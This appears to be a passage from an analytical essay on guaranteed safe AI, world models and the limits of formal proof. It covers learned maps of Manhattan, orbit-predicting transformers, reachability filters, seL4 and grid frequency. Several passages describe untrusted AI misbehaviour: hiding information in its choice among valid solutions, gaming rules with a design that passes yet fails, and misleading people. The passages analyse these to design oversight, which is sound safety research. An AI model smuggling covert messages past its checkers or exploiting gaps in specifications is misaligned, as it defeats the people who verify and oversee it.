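In all these studies, the researchers chose the state variables and knew the equations of motion, but a model that learns everything from sequences has no chosen state variables or known equations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested such models in a setting where the truth is known, the Manhattan street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

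They turned taxi trips into text. Each sequence gives a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next direction. One training set used shortest routes, another used routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and the last used random walks. Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

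The researchers used two tests to see whether the models had learned a coherent map. A taxi can reach an intersection by many routes, but the legal routes from there to a given destination don't depend on how it arrived. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same place. The distinction test checks whether the continuations it allows after routes to different places differ in the right ways. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the model's chosen turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

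| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location readable from the code | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | About 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

A perfect model would score 1 or 100% in every column. A 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

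Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied, adding false streets only when a route couldn't fit the real ones. For the random-walk model, the map included streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips don't explain the model's map.

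A model with such a map can still have nearly perfect next-step accuracy, because many different situations allow the same next steps. The paper's example is a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

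The code was also a poor substitute for a state. A simple linear formula could read the taxi's location from it more than 90% of the time, but that formula doesn't fully translate the code, because the low compression scores mean that other parts of it, left over from the route taken, also affected the predictions. Suppose a verifier proves that the model never turns into a closed street after reaching an intersection from the north. The proof doesn't cover a taxi that reaches the same intersection from the east, because that taxi produces a different code.

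Some of the failure came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-walk experiment with six passes through the data instead of the original study's one. An ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression, and 85% of its routes were valid with 75% detours. They also trained a transformer to predict its own next code, which discourages it from keeping irrelevant history. This model scored 0.71 on compression, 95% of its routes were valid with the same detours, and the remaining errors in its map were sparse and mostly local. All the models still scored 100% on legal next turns, so that test couldn't distinguish better maps from worse ones.

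Varied data also helped. For the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on championship games failed both tests, while a model trained on synthetic games did well on both and played almost perfectly after forced detours. Experts avoid most positions, so their games contain little information about what would happen there. An AI system that plans with a world model also takes detours, because it looks for actions that the people in the training data didn't take.

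### Planetary orbits and the implied force law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Newton's law determines a planet's path from its position, its velocity and the masses involved. To test whether the network relied on these quantities, the researchers gave it a little extra training to predict forces, which can be calculated from them. A network that already represents the forces should need only a few examples to predict them. But after training on 1% of the forces in our solar system, this network predicted the rest poorly.

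They then trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true physical state, the same procedure recovered Newton's law, so the search program wasn't to blame.

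This is strong evidence that the network didn't organise its knowledge around forces, but weaker evidence against its predictions of position, which remained excellent. If a safety specification concerns only the positions of planets on orbits like those in the training data, a wrong force law doesn't matter by itself.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure to design choices in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). The original network cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random code, so it had to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't represent gravity. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the network robust to its own errors.

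The new network learned different things depending on how many past positions it was given. With only two, a linear formula could recover the forces from the network's internal values almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). With 100, a linear formula recovered the forces less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9, but recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. In effect, this network fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. It also predicted better over long horizons, because fitting many points averages out noise.

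Choosing the model with the best predictions would therefore have selected the one without accurate forces. That is the right choice for undisturbed planets, but if a spacecraft fires its engine, continuing the old ellipse gives the wrong path. A model based on forces could in principle add the thrust. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model must learn mechanisms to handle such unfamiliar cases, though they call this speculation and their experiments don't test it.

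They also point out that their method finds only what researchers already know to look for. They searched for forces and ellipses because physicists had discovered both. For a model of a city or an economy, nobody has a complete list of the quantities to look for.

Together, the two sets of experiments show that a model's accurate predictions are good evidence that it will predict more of the same kind of data well, but weak evidence that it will predict what happens after an intervention. They are almost no evidence that the model's code corresponds to the state of the world.

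### Safety filters that work on codes

Some roboticists use the code as the state anyway. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard method from control engineering, inside a learned world model. This approach is appealing because a camera can show many hazards that are hard to define by positions and velocities, such as a bag about to spill.

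In simplified form, the method gives each code z a safety score s(z), which is negative for unsafe situations, and then computes

V(z) = min{s(z), max over actions a of V(F(z, a))},

where F(z, a) is the model's next code after action a. V(z) is the lowest score the system will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V(z) is negative, failure is unavoidable according to the model. A safety filter watches another controller and overrides any action that would make V negative.

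When there are only a few physical variables, a computer can calculate V on a grid. The paper does this in its first test, where a simple car must avoid an obstacle. It compares the filter that works from codes with both the grid solution and a learned filter that receives the car's true state. A good match is evidence that the method can find the right answer in a simple case. But a grid over hundreds of code variables is impossible, so the method estimates V by reinforcement learning, using trial and error inside the world model. The estimate can be too high, and then the filter permits an action it should block. The result is therefore not a proof even about the model, unlike the taxiing theorem.

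A sound calculation of V would still need a link to the world. One natural condition compares codes with codes. Let E be the encoder, which turns images into codes, and let o and o′ be the camera images before and after action a. Then require

‖E(o′) − F(E(o), a)‖ ≤ e

for every image and action. This removes the problem of scale, because multiplying all codes by 1,000 multiplies both e and the safety margin. Engineers can also measure the left-hand side on recorded data, although a bound for all images needs a regularity premise, as it did for the vessel.

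But a useless encoder can satisfy the condition perfectly. If E gives every image the same code and F never changes it, the error is always zero. A proof would therefore need a second condition, that every unsafe situation has a code with a negative score. No encoder can meet it if the camera doesn't show the difference between safe and unsafe situations. For example, a sealed box of glasses looks identical to a sealed empty box, but dropping them has different consequences. More sensors can help with a hazard that someone has thought of, but a small e is no evidence that the code includes hazards that nobody has thought of.

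### The physical accuracy of current video models

The largest world models generate video, and some developers offer them for training and testing robots. Researchers usually judge them by that video, which doesn't require knowing what the models' internal codes mean. In 2026, the results depended heavily on the type of test.

Leading models score close to the maximum for physics on WorldModelBench, which checks for five kinds of violation, such as objects passing through each other. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) lists physics scores of 4.80 out of 5 for Google's Veo 3 and 4.84 for OpenAI's Sora 2. Kling 2.6 had a perfect 5, but it also had the lowest score for following instructions among the five general video models listed, 1.59 out of 3. A flawless video of something else doesn't help anyone who plans with a world model, because they need to know what a particular action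 leads to.

Measuring the videos gives a less favourable result. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) sets 40 controlled tasks in mechanics, optics, fluids, heat and other areas, and checks quantities in the videos against physical relationships. Across 1,280 videos from eight models, the best model scored 57.76 out of 100. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scales, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But measurement can reveal errors that most viewers miss, such as a ball accelerating downwards at 7 metres per second squared instead of 9.8.

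For robots, many of the errors involve contact. *WorldPhy* (2026) tested 13 world models on 300 robot tasks, with more than 12,000 human ratings, and found persistent weaknesses in modeling how objects behave when they touch and how they support each other. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) found violations of momentum and energy conservation around impacts. Small errors in position change the outcome most when objects make contact, as with the cart and the wall.

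Specialised training seems to help. In the *RoboProbe* benchmark (2026), three models built for physical tasks had fewer violations of the laws of physics on average than two general video generators. *RoboProbe* warns that its automatic scores can be used to rank models but not to estimate how often each one breaks those laws.

These scores are averages over chosen tasks, not error bounds, and they cover only what a video shows. A viewer can estimate an object's speed from the frames, but not its mass or temperature, and can't tell whether a valve behind a wall is open.

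Video models can still be useful for finding failures, which requires much less of them than proving safety. If a robot drops a tray in the model, engineers can repeat the situation with a real robot and see whether it happens. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary experiment, but engineers may not discover that a safety proof was wrong until there is an accident. Akinwande and colleagues cite robotics research in which failures found in a world model also occurred in real systems.

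## Whether a proof about a model can support a safety claim

A safety proof, unlike a search for failures, requires trust in the world model. Sceptics doubt that anyone can justify trusting it enough, and their argument has three steps.

1. Guaranteed safe AI needs a small mismatch between model and world, over a wide domain and a long horizon.
2. A bound on that mismatch depends on premises that data can't confirm, such as a limit on how irregularly the world behaves between observations.
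3. A conclusion is no more certain than its premises, so the proof can't be the main ground for confidence that the system is safe.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the proof contains an error and a 5% chance that the mismatch bound is wrong. The chance that the argument fails is at most 6%. A perfect proof would lower this to 5%, and only better evidence about the world could lower it further. The proof is still necessary, because a mismatch bound by itself doesn't show that the model avoids the unsafe states.

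### Older versions of the argument

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, made a similar argument about software. A proof can establish what an algorithm does because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is part of a physical process. Fetzer concluded that no general method of proof could guarantee the program's performance with complete reliability, even in theory. Critics replied in a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, that program verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. That is a fair defence of ordinary verification, but it is less help to Tegmark and Omohundro, who want the probability of harm to be zero wherever a proof exists.

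*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) is about models of groundwater and rock chemistry, some of which supported plans for a nuclear waste repository in Nevada. Proof works in a closed system, where the truth of a statement depends only on what its symbols mean. A groundwater model is open, because nobody has measured how easily water flows through every block of rock and the modeller has to assume that many processes don't matter. Such a model can match the measurements because two wrong assumptions cancel each other out.

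They also criticise a routine that resembles the testing of neural networks. Modellers fit a model to part of the data, compare it with the rest and call a good match "verification". But the first comparison is usually poor, so the modellers adjust the model again, and the test data become part of the fitting.

Their logical argument is too general to count against any particular proposal. It implies that no general claim about nature is certain, which applies to the strength of steel as much as to groundwater, yet people still rely on steel bridges. The record of past predictions is a better reason for concern. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared a model's predictions with what later happened, and none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Such failures usually happened because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions changed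 in a way they hadn't anticipated.

Modellers have never agreed on what follows from this. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) cites some who consider validation essential and others who consider it impossible. Oreskes and colleagues do accept that confidence comes in degrees, and that a model is more likely to be sound if its predictions succeed in many different circumstances.

### Readable models based on science

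Proponents reply that a world model can consist of scientific equations that experts read and audit. Such a model can draw on evidence from outside the system, just as the engineer used physics and the vessel's insulation to put an upper limit on its heat loss. For systems that follow well-tested laws, this is a good answer to the claim that data can't support a mismatch bound.

But an audit takes a lot of expert time, and a readable model can still omit something. Groundwater models use known equations of flow that anyone with the training can read. A model can satisfy all of those equations and still be wrong about what lies underground or fail to anticipate a change in the climate.

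*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a model often needs to be right at only one level of detail. Its example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but a simple description with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that this description has no certified error bound. A robot can also win a match while missing many balls, so the example is evidence that crude models can support good performance, but not that they can support a guarantee.

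A readable model must also describe the machine that is running. A proof about a DNA synthesiser's design applies to a machine in a laboratory only if the machine's circuits match the drawings and nobody has altered them. Checking this requires physically inspecting the machine, and the inspection has to be repeated if other people have access to it.

### The cost of a wider model

An over-approximate model can be vague and still be correct. Ammann's example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. A safety proof may not need the exact value.

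It is difficult to choose how vague the model should be. Suppose an engineer adds an allowance for error to the model of the heated vessel, whose temperature must stay below 80 degrees. Heat loss shrinks temperature differences at a rate of at least 0.024 per minute, so the mismatch cannot exceed the allowance divided by 0.024. The table shows the effect of different allowances, with invented figures for the engineer's confidence in each.

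| Allowance for error (degrees per minute) | Confidence that it covers the true error | Largest mismatch (degrees) | Predicted peak must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 50% | 1.25 | 78.75 |
| 0.12 | 90% | 5 | 75 |
| 0.24 | 97% | 10 | 70 |
| 0.48 | 99.5% | 20 | 60 |

Suppose the reaction in the vessel needs at least 70 degrees. With an allowance of 0.24 or more, the verifier can't approve any useful plan, even if many of those plans are safe. The engineer can therefore have at most about 97% confidence in a useful proof, and a better verifier wouldn't raise that limit.

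More measurements could raise the engineer's confidence in a small allowance. Changing the vessel could also help. If engineers double the minimum heat loss and the model error stays the same, every mismatch in the table halves, and an allowance of 0.24 permits predicted peaks of up to 75 degrees. Heating the vessel would then cost more. Omohundro has argued for this general approach of designing systems to be easy to verify.

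Ammann applies over-approximation to machines that make DNA to order. A program could check every pairing of a protein that a virus produces with a protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing would let the virus in, the virus can't infect a person. This check avoids having to predict the full course of an infection, which would take an impossible amount of measurement and computation.

Ammann acknowledges that the test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. A simpler test for binding alone would flag many useful drugs. Ammann suggests developing an antibody against each potential threat and refusing to make a sequence only if no antibody against it is possible. This permits more useful work, but the safety claim then also depends on the antibodies working and reaching patients in time.

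In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proofs about biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since about 40% of human RNA is still unknown. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds also calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be narrow enough to be useful, and asks for a demonstration.

This is too strong as a general claim, because the water tank and the vessel both have useful over-approximations. The claim is much more plausible for human behaviour. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and the essay doesn't describe one.

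Omohundro, also commenting on the essay, describes a DNA safeguard that avoids modelling biology. A biosafety board lists the permitted sequences, and the synthesiser refuses to make anything else. The proof covers only the synthesiser and its protection against tampering, not the board's judgement that a listed sequence is harmless. The safeguard in effect treats every unlisted sequence as dangerous, so researchers have to wait for approval whenever they need a new one.

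### Narrow domains and short horizons

A smaller domain needs a smaller model. Like Dalrymple in 2024, Ammann favours using the approach on well-understood systems such as electricity grids, but doesn't recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify formally what is safe.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates of guaranteed safe AI refer to closed, well-understood systems when they argue that it is feasible, but to current or near-future AI in general when they argue that it is needed, though the two arguments often come from different people. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together cover a lot of ground, especially if they protect critical infrastructure from attack. That is a reasonable case for investment, but verified power grids and water systems would only make a general AI system's attacks less likely to succeed, not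 prove that the AI system itself is safe.

Ammann also proposes a way to get narrow answers from a powerful AI system without trusting it or modeling its motives. The system must supply a solution and prove that it is the only correct one. It can then convey at most one bit of information, by answering or declining to answer, so it can't hide a message in its choice of solution.

The drawback of requiring a unique solution is that most practical problems have many acceptable ones. If a grid has 1,024 equally good schedules, the choice between them can carry 10 bits of information. Ammann's fallback is to cap that information instead.

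Short horizons give the mismatch less time to grow, but they also leave less time to find the next proof, so Ammann would choose the horizon case by case. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with measurements. Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but argues that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but monitoring is still useful when the guarantee depends on a mismatch bound, because the monitor tests that bound and a proof about the model can't.

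Monitoring helps only if the system has a safe state that it can still reach. A vessel can cool down, but an email can't be taken back once someone has read it. An alarm also casts doubt on the calculation of how much time is left. Suppose an engineer assumes a model error of at most 0.01 and proves that the backup controller has one second to act after an alarm. If the alarm sounds because the true error is 0.1, the backup may have much less than a second.

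### Proofs that engineers already use

Proponents also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions, and that a proof makes its assumptions explicit. The best evidence that this is valuable comes from software.

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls which other programs can use which parts of a computer's memory. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code meets its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted. For example, it assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct, that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state, and that nobody has tampered with the hardware. It also assumes that devices able to write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.

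The developers have turned some assumptions into theorems. On several types of processor, they no longer have to trust the C compiler, because a tool verifies the machine code it produces. They believe they could in principle do the same for the remaining software. But some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and people have to check those in other ways.

The developers acknowledge that one of the listed assumptions is false. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The model omits timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes. The developers therefore claim only that secrets don't leak through the channels in the model.

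They also tell readers who worry about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead, because those are much more likely to cause problems. The sceptics conclude the same, but these writers consider the proof well worth having. It lets a reviewer examine a short list of assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code.

But a list of assumptions can be wrong or incomplete. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems that had machine-checked proofs and kept copies of the same data on several computers. They found 16 bugs: two in specifications, three in verification tools and 11 in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

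In the Chapar system, for example, servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can lose or repeat messages, but the verified algorithm assumed a reliable network. A repeated message could overwrite newer data, so a user might see the answer to a request but not the request itself. Verdi crashed when only part of a client's message had arrived, because it assumed that a single read would return the whole message. A bug in IronFleet's tools could make them accept incorrect programs.

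Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, whereas mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. The study covered only three prototypes and didn't look for faults in the operating systems or hardware. Still, the proofs seem to have worked where they applied, and the remaining failures came from false assumptions.

This helped the researchers decide where to test. The connecting code, specifications and scripts were typically only a few hundred lines, and a toolkit aimed at them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A world model has no similarly small part to target, because each of its variables stands for something physical and could be wrong.

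Physical engineering depends less on proof. Omohundro cites chip designers, whose rules give strong assurance that a chip will match its digital description. But an attacker can look for conditions in which it doesn't. In the Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows, which can't happen in the digital description.

Rules for building bridges have a similar weakness. They work well for engineers who want a sound bridge, but an AI system that searches for the cheapest design satisfying every rule may find one that collapses, because the people who wrote the rules never imagined such a design. A proof that the design follows the rules would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the bridge is safe. Engineering offers a precedent for relying on proofs about software and digital logic, but for physical structures, engineers also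 rely on testing, safety margins and long experience with similar designs.

### What cheap proofs change

In early 2025 Ammann wrote that software verification had taken too much human labour to be widely used, but that AI was starting to change this. AI has since become far better at writing proofs. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which Alpöge had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

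*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compile and that one independent checker needed less than 28 minutes for the full proof. People still find the proof hard to follow. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft that aims to explain it in conventional mathematical language, but it assumes 13 steps that it does not fully prove. A proof can therefore be trustworthy before anyone has explained it, which is what a gatekeeper needs if an untrusted AI system writes its proofs.

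Computers checked that the code compiles, that it proves the stated theorem and that every step is valid. But experts had to confirm that the Lean statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. That statement is short and uses only well-understood mathematics. The statement of a safety theorem would include the entire world model and the safety specification, so people would have far more to check.

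They would also need to check the proof's physical assumptions. Sutherland found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A safety proof for the vessel might also assume that a relief valve opens by 77 degrees. Lean can list that assumption among the theorem's premises, but someone has to test the valve to see whether it is true.

Proofs that are easy to produce can still indirectly reduce the 5% chance that the mismatch bound is wrong. An engineer could remove or weaken the assumptions one at a time and see whether an AI system can still prove safety. If the proof works without the assumption about the valve, nobody needs to test the valve for that purpose. If it fails when the minimum heat loss is 10% lower, the insulation is worth measuring carefully. Oreskes and colleagues consider this kind of "what if" analysis one of the best uses of a model.

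Stronger provers could also find tighter enclosures. A verifier might then approve plans even when engineers build a larger allowance for error into the model. Assumptions about software, such as the correctness of seL4's start-up code, could become theorems with little effort, and a system could verify its next action more often.

But when proofs are easy to produce, it is also easy to choose the assumptions that give the desired answer. A developer could try a hundred plausible world models and publish the one in which the product is provably safe. The proof would be correct, but a reader who saw only that proof wouldn't know about the other 99 models. Oreskes and colleagues warn scientists to be suspicious when asked to use a model to validate a predetermined result. An independent body could reduce this risk by deciding which model to use before the developer looks for a proof.

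AI may improve the models as well as the proofs. Ammann expects it to speed up the writing of models and to find gaps in specifications by generating surprising consequences. An AI system might well find, for example, that a model omits a relief valve. If a search finds no further omissions, that is some evidence that the model is complete, and it is better evidence if the same search has found omissions deliberately hidden in other models.

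### A grid controller and a general agent

The sceptical argument applies very differently to an AI system that balances an electricity grid and to one that carries out open-ended tasks for a company. The table compares the two systems on each of the four premises of the transfer argument.

| Premise | Grid controller | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A large calculation with a known structure | Feasible for the agent's permissions, but unclear for its effects on people |
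| Correspondence | Meters measure frequency, voltage and current | No instrument measures whether the agent has misled someone |
| Error | Physical laws limit how fast the grid can change | No known law limits how people and other AI systems will respond |
| Specification | Operators already have numerical limits | Nobody has a complete list of unacceptable outcomes |

Grid frequency shows how a useful over-approximation works. When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. Before any reserves respond, the rate of fall is

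f₀p/(2H),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, p is the lost power as a share of the generators' total capacity, and H is the time in seconds for which the energy stored in their rotation could supply that capacity. With f₀ at 50 hertz, H at 5 seconds and a loss of 2%, the frequency falls by 0.1 hertz per second. If it may fall by at most 0.5 hertz, reserves have 5 seconds to replace the lost power.

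The model needs only the largest loss that can occur at once, not a prediction of which power station will fail or when. To be more cautious, an engineer could allow for a loss of 4%. This is possible but expensive, because the operator then needs twice as much reserve power and has only 2.5 seconds to bring it in.

The size of the largest power loss is still an empirical premise. Thousands of solar installations might share a setting that disconnects them all at the same frequency. If that removed 10% of the power, the frequency would fall by 0.5 hertz in one second, and the proof would no longer apply. Engineers can look for shared settings by reading the equipment's documentation and testing samples. The evidence for the premise can become quite strong, though never as strong as the proof.

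Avoiding blackouts is also a simpler specification than avoiding harm. Dalrymple's example specification for a grid refers to people who would not have been harmed if the controller had done nothing. Verifying this specification would require a model of hospitals, traffic lights and home medical equipment as well as the grid.

For the general agent, a verifier could assume that people may respond in any way. This certainly over-approximates human behaviour, but it makes most claims about outcomes unprovable. For example, the verifier could not prove that sending an email is safe, because the assumption allows a reader to do something terrible after reading it.

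Some claims about the agent's permissions remain provable. Suppose all its payments pass through a verified program that blocks any payment that would take the total above £1,000. A proof can show that the agent never spends more than this through the program, whatever messages the agent receives. Like the seL4 proof, this one relies on assumptions, here that the program and hardware work as specified and that the agent has no other way to pay. It doesn't show that the agent spends the £1,000 harmlessly. Proofs of this kind can still support part of a safety case by establishing limits on what a general agent can do, even if nobody can model the agent's effects.

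### Where the neural ODE analogy is weak

Neural ODEs make the problem look harder than it is for some world models. A plain neural ODE learns its equations from recorded trajectories, while a power grid model can use circuit laws and equipment specifications. A plain neural ODE also predicts a single path, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues' world model can allow many outcomes and can therefore be correct without being precise. Engineers can add a disturbance term to a neural ODE so that it also allows many outcomes, so this second difference is in how people usually use the models.

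A bound on the distance between two trajectories may also be stricter than the safety claim requires. The grid calculation tracks one frequency and leaves out almost everything else about the grid. A model that gets most details wrong could still support that proof if it never underestimates how fast the frequency can fall.

The worst-case results for neural ODEs also allow the true system to differ from the model wherever that does the most damage. Natural errors aren't chosen to cause harm, so the average case is usually better. This is less reassuring when a planner searches for actions that are acceptable under the model, or when an attacker looks for the model's mistakes.

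In other respects neural ODEs make the problem look easier, because a vessel, unlike a person, doesn't respond to what engineers believe about it. If a proof shows that attackers won't use a certain route into a network because it is too expensive, publishing the proof gives them a reason to look for a cheaper way to use it. Relying on a correct model can therefore make it wrong.

Most neural ODE studies also start with the state variables and the unsafe set already chosen. Both choices are hard for a general agent, and people may disagree about them. Two groups could accept the same predictions about an agent that influences voters and still disagree about whether it is safe, and more data about the agent's effects wouldn't settle that disagreement.
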